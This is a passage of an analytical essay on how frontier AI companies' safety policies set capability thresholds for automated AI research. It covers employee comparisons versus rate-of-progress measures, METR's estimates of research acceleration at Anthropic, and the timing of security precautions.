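Showing that a system is above a high percentile also requires many baseliners. A system exactly at the 90th percentile would outscore 29 randomly chosen people about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). So an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a system is above that level needs at least 29 people, and with only 29, the system has to beat all of them. For the 99th percentile, the minimum is 299. The 9 to 13 specialists who attempted each ABC-Bench task were enough to show that a model was competent in this sense, but too few to show that it was expert, however well it scored.

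### A job at the company

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, defined a capability threshold by comparison to an employee. A model's capability for AI self-improvement counted as "High" if its impact was "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The next level, "Critical", required either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

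From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". This is probably harder to reach than OpenAI's threshold, although an entry-level researcher sounds like a lower bar than a mid-career engineer. Anthropic's threshold requires a model to do the whole job, while OpenAI's requires only that researchers benefit as much as they would from having a mid-career engineer as an assistant. If AI helped every researcher get twice as much done, that would count towards OpenAI's threshold even if the AI couldn't do anyone's job alone.

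An entry-level job also changes as AI improves. Once models write most of the routine code, a company will hire junior researchers for the work that models can't do, so the threshold rises as models approach it. OpenAI avoided this by fixing the comparison at 2024, but over time, fewer people will remember accurately how long work took then.

In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 against its threshold using tasks that included code changes its own engineers had made, machine learning competitions and 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. GPT-5 solved almost none of those 20 problems, and OpenAI concluded that the model was below the threshold. The result is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 couldn't do the hard parts of an engineer's work, but none of the tests measured the model's impact on researchers, which is what the threshold concerns.

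Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its automated tests by February 2026, so its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought that improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was a problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, partly because of its own test results, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

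People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's early 2025 study estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but it had slowed them down.

### From an employee to a rate of progress

Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, defines its threshold by the speed of AI progress instead of by comparison with an employee. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the automation of AI research is a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

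The measure Anthropic used in 2026 was already in its October 2024 policy as an alternative to the employee threshold. That policy set the level at two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had both kinds of threshold in 2025, one for AI that could substantially accelerate AI progress and one for AI that could fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities.

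A company has good reasons to base a capability threshold on the rate of research progress rather than on whether a model can replace an employee. Automated research is dangerous because faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix problems. Progress can speed up a lot before a model can replace anyone, and METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. A rate of progress is also easier to define than a job whose content changes every few months.

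Anthropic doesn't seem to have replaced a threshold it was approaching with a more distant one, although a company in that position has an interest in doing so. By its own account, it kept the threshold its models were closer to reaching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for the rate of progress.

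Cotra also estimates how much AI must help researchers to double the rate of progress. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model the pace of algorithmic improvement grows only with the square root of their labour. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra concludes that AI would need to multiply labour by about four to nine at first, and perhaps by ten now, because each new improvement is harder to find.

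The same model gives a rough comparison with OpenAI's "High" threshold. If each researcher gets an equally productive assistant, labour doubles and algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would then be only 20% to 30% faster. On these assumptions, a company could cross OpenAI's threshold long before it crossed Anthropic's, although the public may find "mid-career engineer" more alarming than "twice as fast".

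A rate of progress also needs a baseline. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

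Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This is probably the best reading of the central estimate, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, while METR used the rate over a particular period. If the fastest rate was 20% higher than METR's figure, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline was too high and the true increase is larger. It also matters how much of the increase AI caused. If progress doubled and AI was responsible for 60% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.6 times as fast.

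Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. Anyone with access to a model can give it a programming test, but only the company has the data to measure how fast its own research is moving. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### Code that passes tests but not review

Someone who infers from a model's success on tasks that it can do a job assumes that work that passes a test also meets an employer's standard. METR checked this assumption in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to open-source programs, where a repair counts as a success if the program then passes automated tests.

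METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and asked them to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to add them to the program. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, which shows how much reviewers' opinions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

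Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke something else. Others worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters because maintainers will have to read and modify the code for years.

The 68% figure is based on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. The comparison also disadvantaged the models, which had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors had usually revised their changes after comments from reviewers. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may already avoid them. The study is good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work a model produces, but weak evidence about what a model could produce with a reviewer's help.

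Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original task suite, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, so the extrapolated horizons would be around nine hours and six hours.

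Part of this gap may come from whose time the companies used. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If the internal figures are based on staff who know their projects well, that difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold. The rest could come from vague instructions, stricter standards or errors in the extrapolation.

### Tasks that call for judgement

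A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an argument is good. Most evaluations leave such tasks out because no program can check the answers. Kinniment and colleagues included two in METR's November 2026 update.

In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Staff graded the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design could meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using.

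This task is closer to a researcher's job than almost any other AI test, because the people who would use the designs scored them. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often staff would accept a colleague's design. If they accept only one human design in ten, they would reject all 20 designs in a human-written set about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fair comparison would mix human and AI designs and hide who wrote them.

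In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Like the virology test's answer key, the standard comes from other people's ratings, so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with the raters as well as for reasoning badly. A company that wants an AI colleague to share its researchers' sense of what is convincing would count both as failures.

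Faisal notes that the judgement tasks are few, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year suggests that models are improving, but two grades from a small set of tasks aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. The results show that in late 2026 models still lacked something METR expects of its own researchers, even though they matched or beat skilled people on its coding tasks.

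### Speeding up work without filling a role

Someone who cares about the pace of research can accept all of this and still think employees are the wrong comparison, because AI can change how people organise their work without filling any human role.

Suppose a researcher spends 70% of the week writing code and running experiments, and the other 30% deciding what to try next and explaining it to colleagues. A model speeds up the first part tenfold and doesn't help with the second. The same work now takes 7% + 30% = 37% of a week, so the researcher works 2.7 times as fast. The model would still fail any test of whether it could replace the researcher, because it can't do the 30%.

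METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) pilots a more direct way to measure this effect. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, and it used a single task with an easily measured result. But it tested how much more people get done when their AI improves, which neither a percentile nor a job description captures.

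The two kinds of measure can give very different answers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, yet METR estimated the same year that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Both can be right, because Owen asked whether AI can do the research without people, while METR estimated how fast people and AI do it together. Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with that comparison, but such self-reports have been wrong before.

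Even if AI did the coding and experiments in the example instantly, the remaining 30%, which is judgement, would cap the speed-up at 3.3 times, less than the four to nine times that Cotra's model requires to double overall progress. Either AI is already helping with judgement, or judgement takes less of researchers' time than in the example.

Researchers might also reorganise their work so that they need less judgement. With enough agents and computing power, they could test ten ideas overnight and keep the best, instead of having to choose the most promising one to test. Junior researchers never worked that way, so comparing the agents with a junior researcher would miss this change. The approach works only for ideas that take little time and computing power to test, since a company can't try ten versions of its largest training run.

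### Early and late alarms

When a threshold triggers precautions, an error in the human baseline can make them begin too early or too late. Suppose a company promises to tighten security once a model matches specialists, who would average 50 points on the company's test under good conditions. The model now scores 30 and gains five points a month.

| Human baseline | Score | Precautions begin |
|---|---|---|
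| Tired or poorly paid specialists | 40 | After 2 months, 2 months early |
| Specialists under good conditions | 50 | After 4 months |
| Best of several specialists on each task | 70 | After 8 months, 4 months late |

The other kinds of threshold can be too weak or too strong in the same way. Comparing an AI with all licensed doctors sets a weaker threshold than comparing it with heart specialists. Requiring it to automate an entire job is stronger than requiring it to double the job's output. A threshold of doubling the rate of progress is too strong if AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, because progress then has to become faster still to count as double.

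For safety, a late alarm is usually worse than an early one. A company that tightens its security two months early spends money and perhaps delays a product, but if it acts four months late, someone may already have stolen the model, and the company can't get it back. Early alarms also do harm, because staff who have seen several false ones will take the next less seriously, and managers will be tempted to rewrite the threshold. Still, a company that is unsure which baseline to use for a safety threshold should choose the weaker one.

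Measuring progress also takes time, so a threshold based on it is prone to trigger late. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in that month's system card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for a period that had begun almost a year earlier. The disagreement may be about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. But if METR is right, Anthropic had probably been near or past its threshold for some time before anyone could say so with confidence. The policy partly allows for this, because it also applies when Anthropic only expects a doubling.

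A company can compensate for such delays by acting before a model reaches the threshold. If new security measures take three months to install and the model gains five points a month, the company should start when the model is 15 points short. In the example, that means starting at 35 points, a month from now, or sooner if progress is speeding up.
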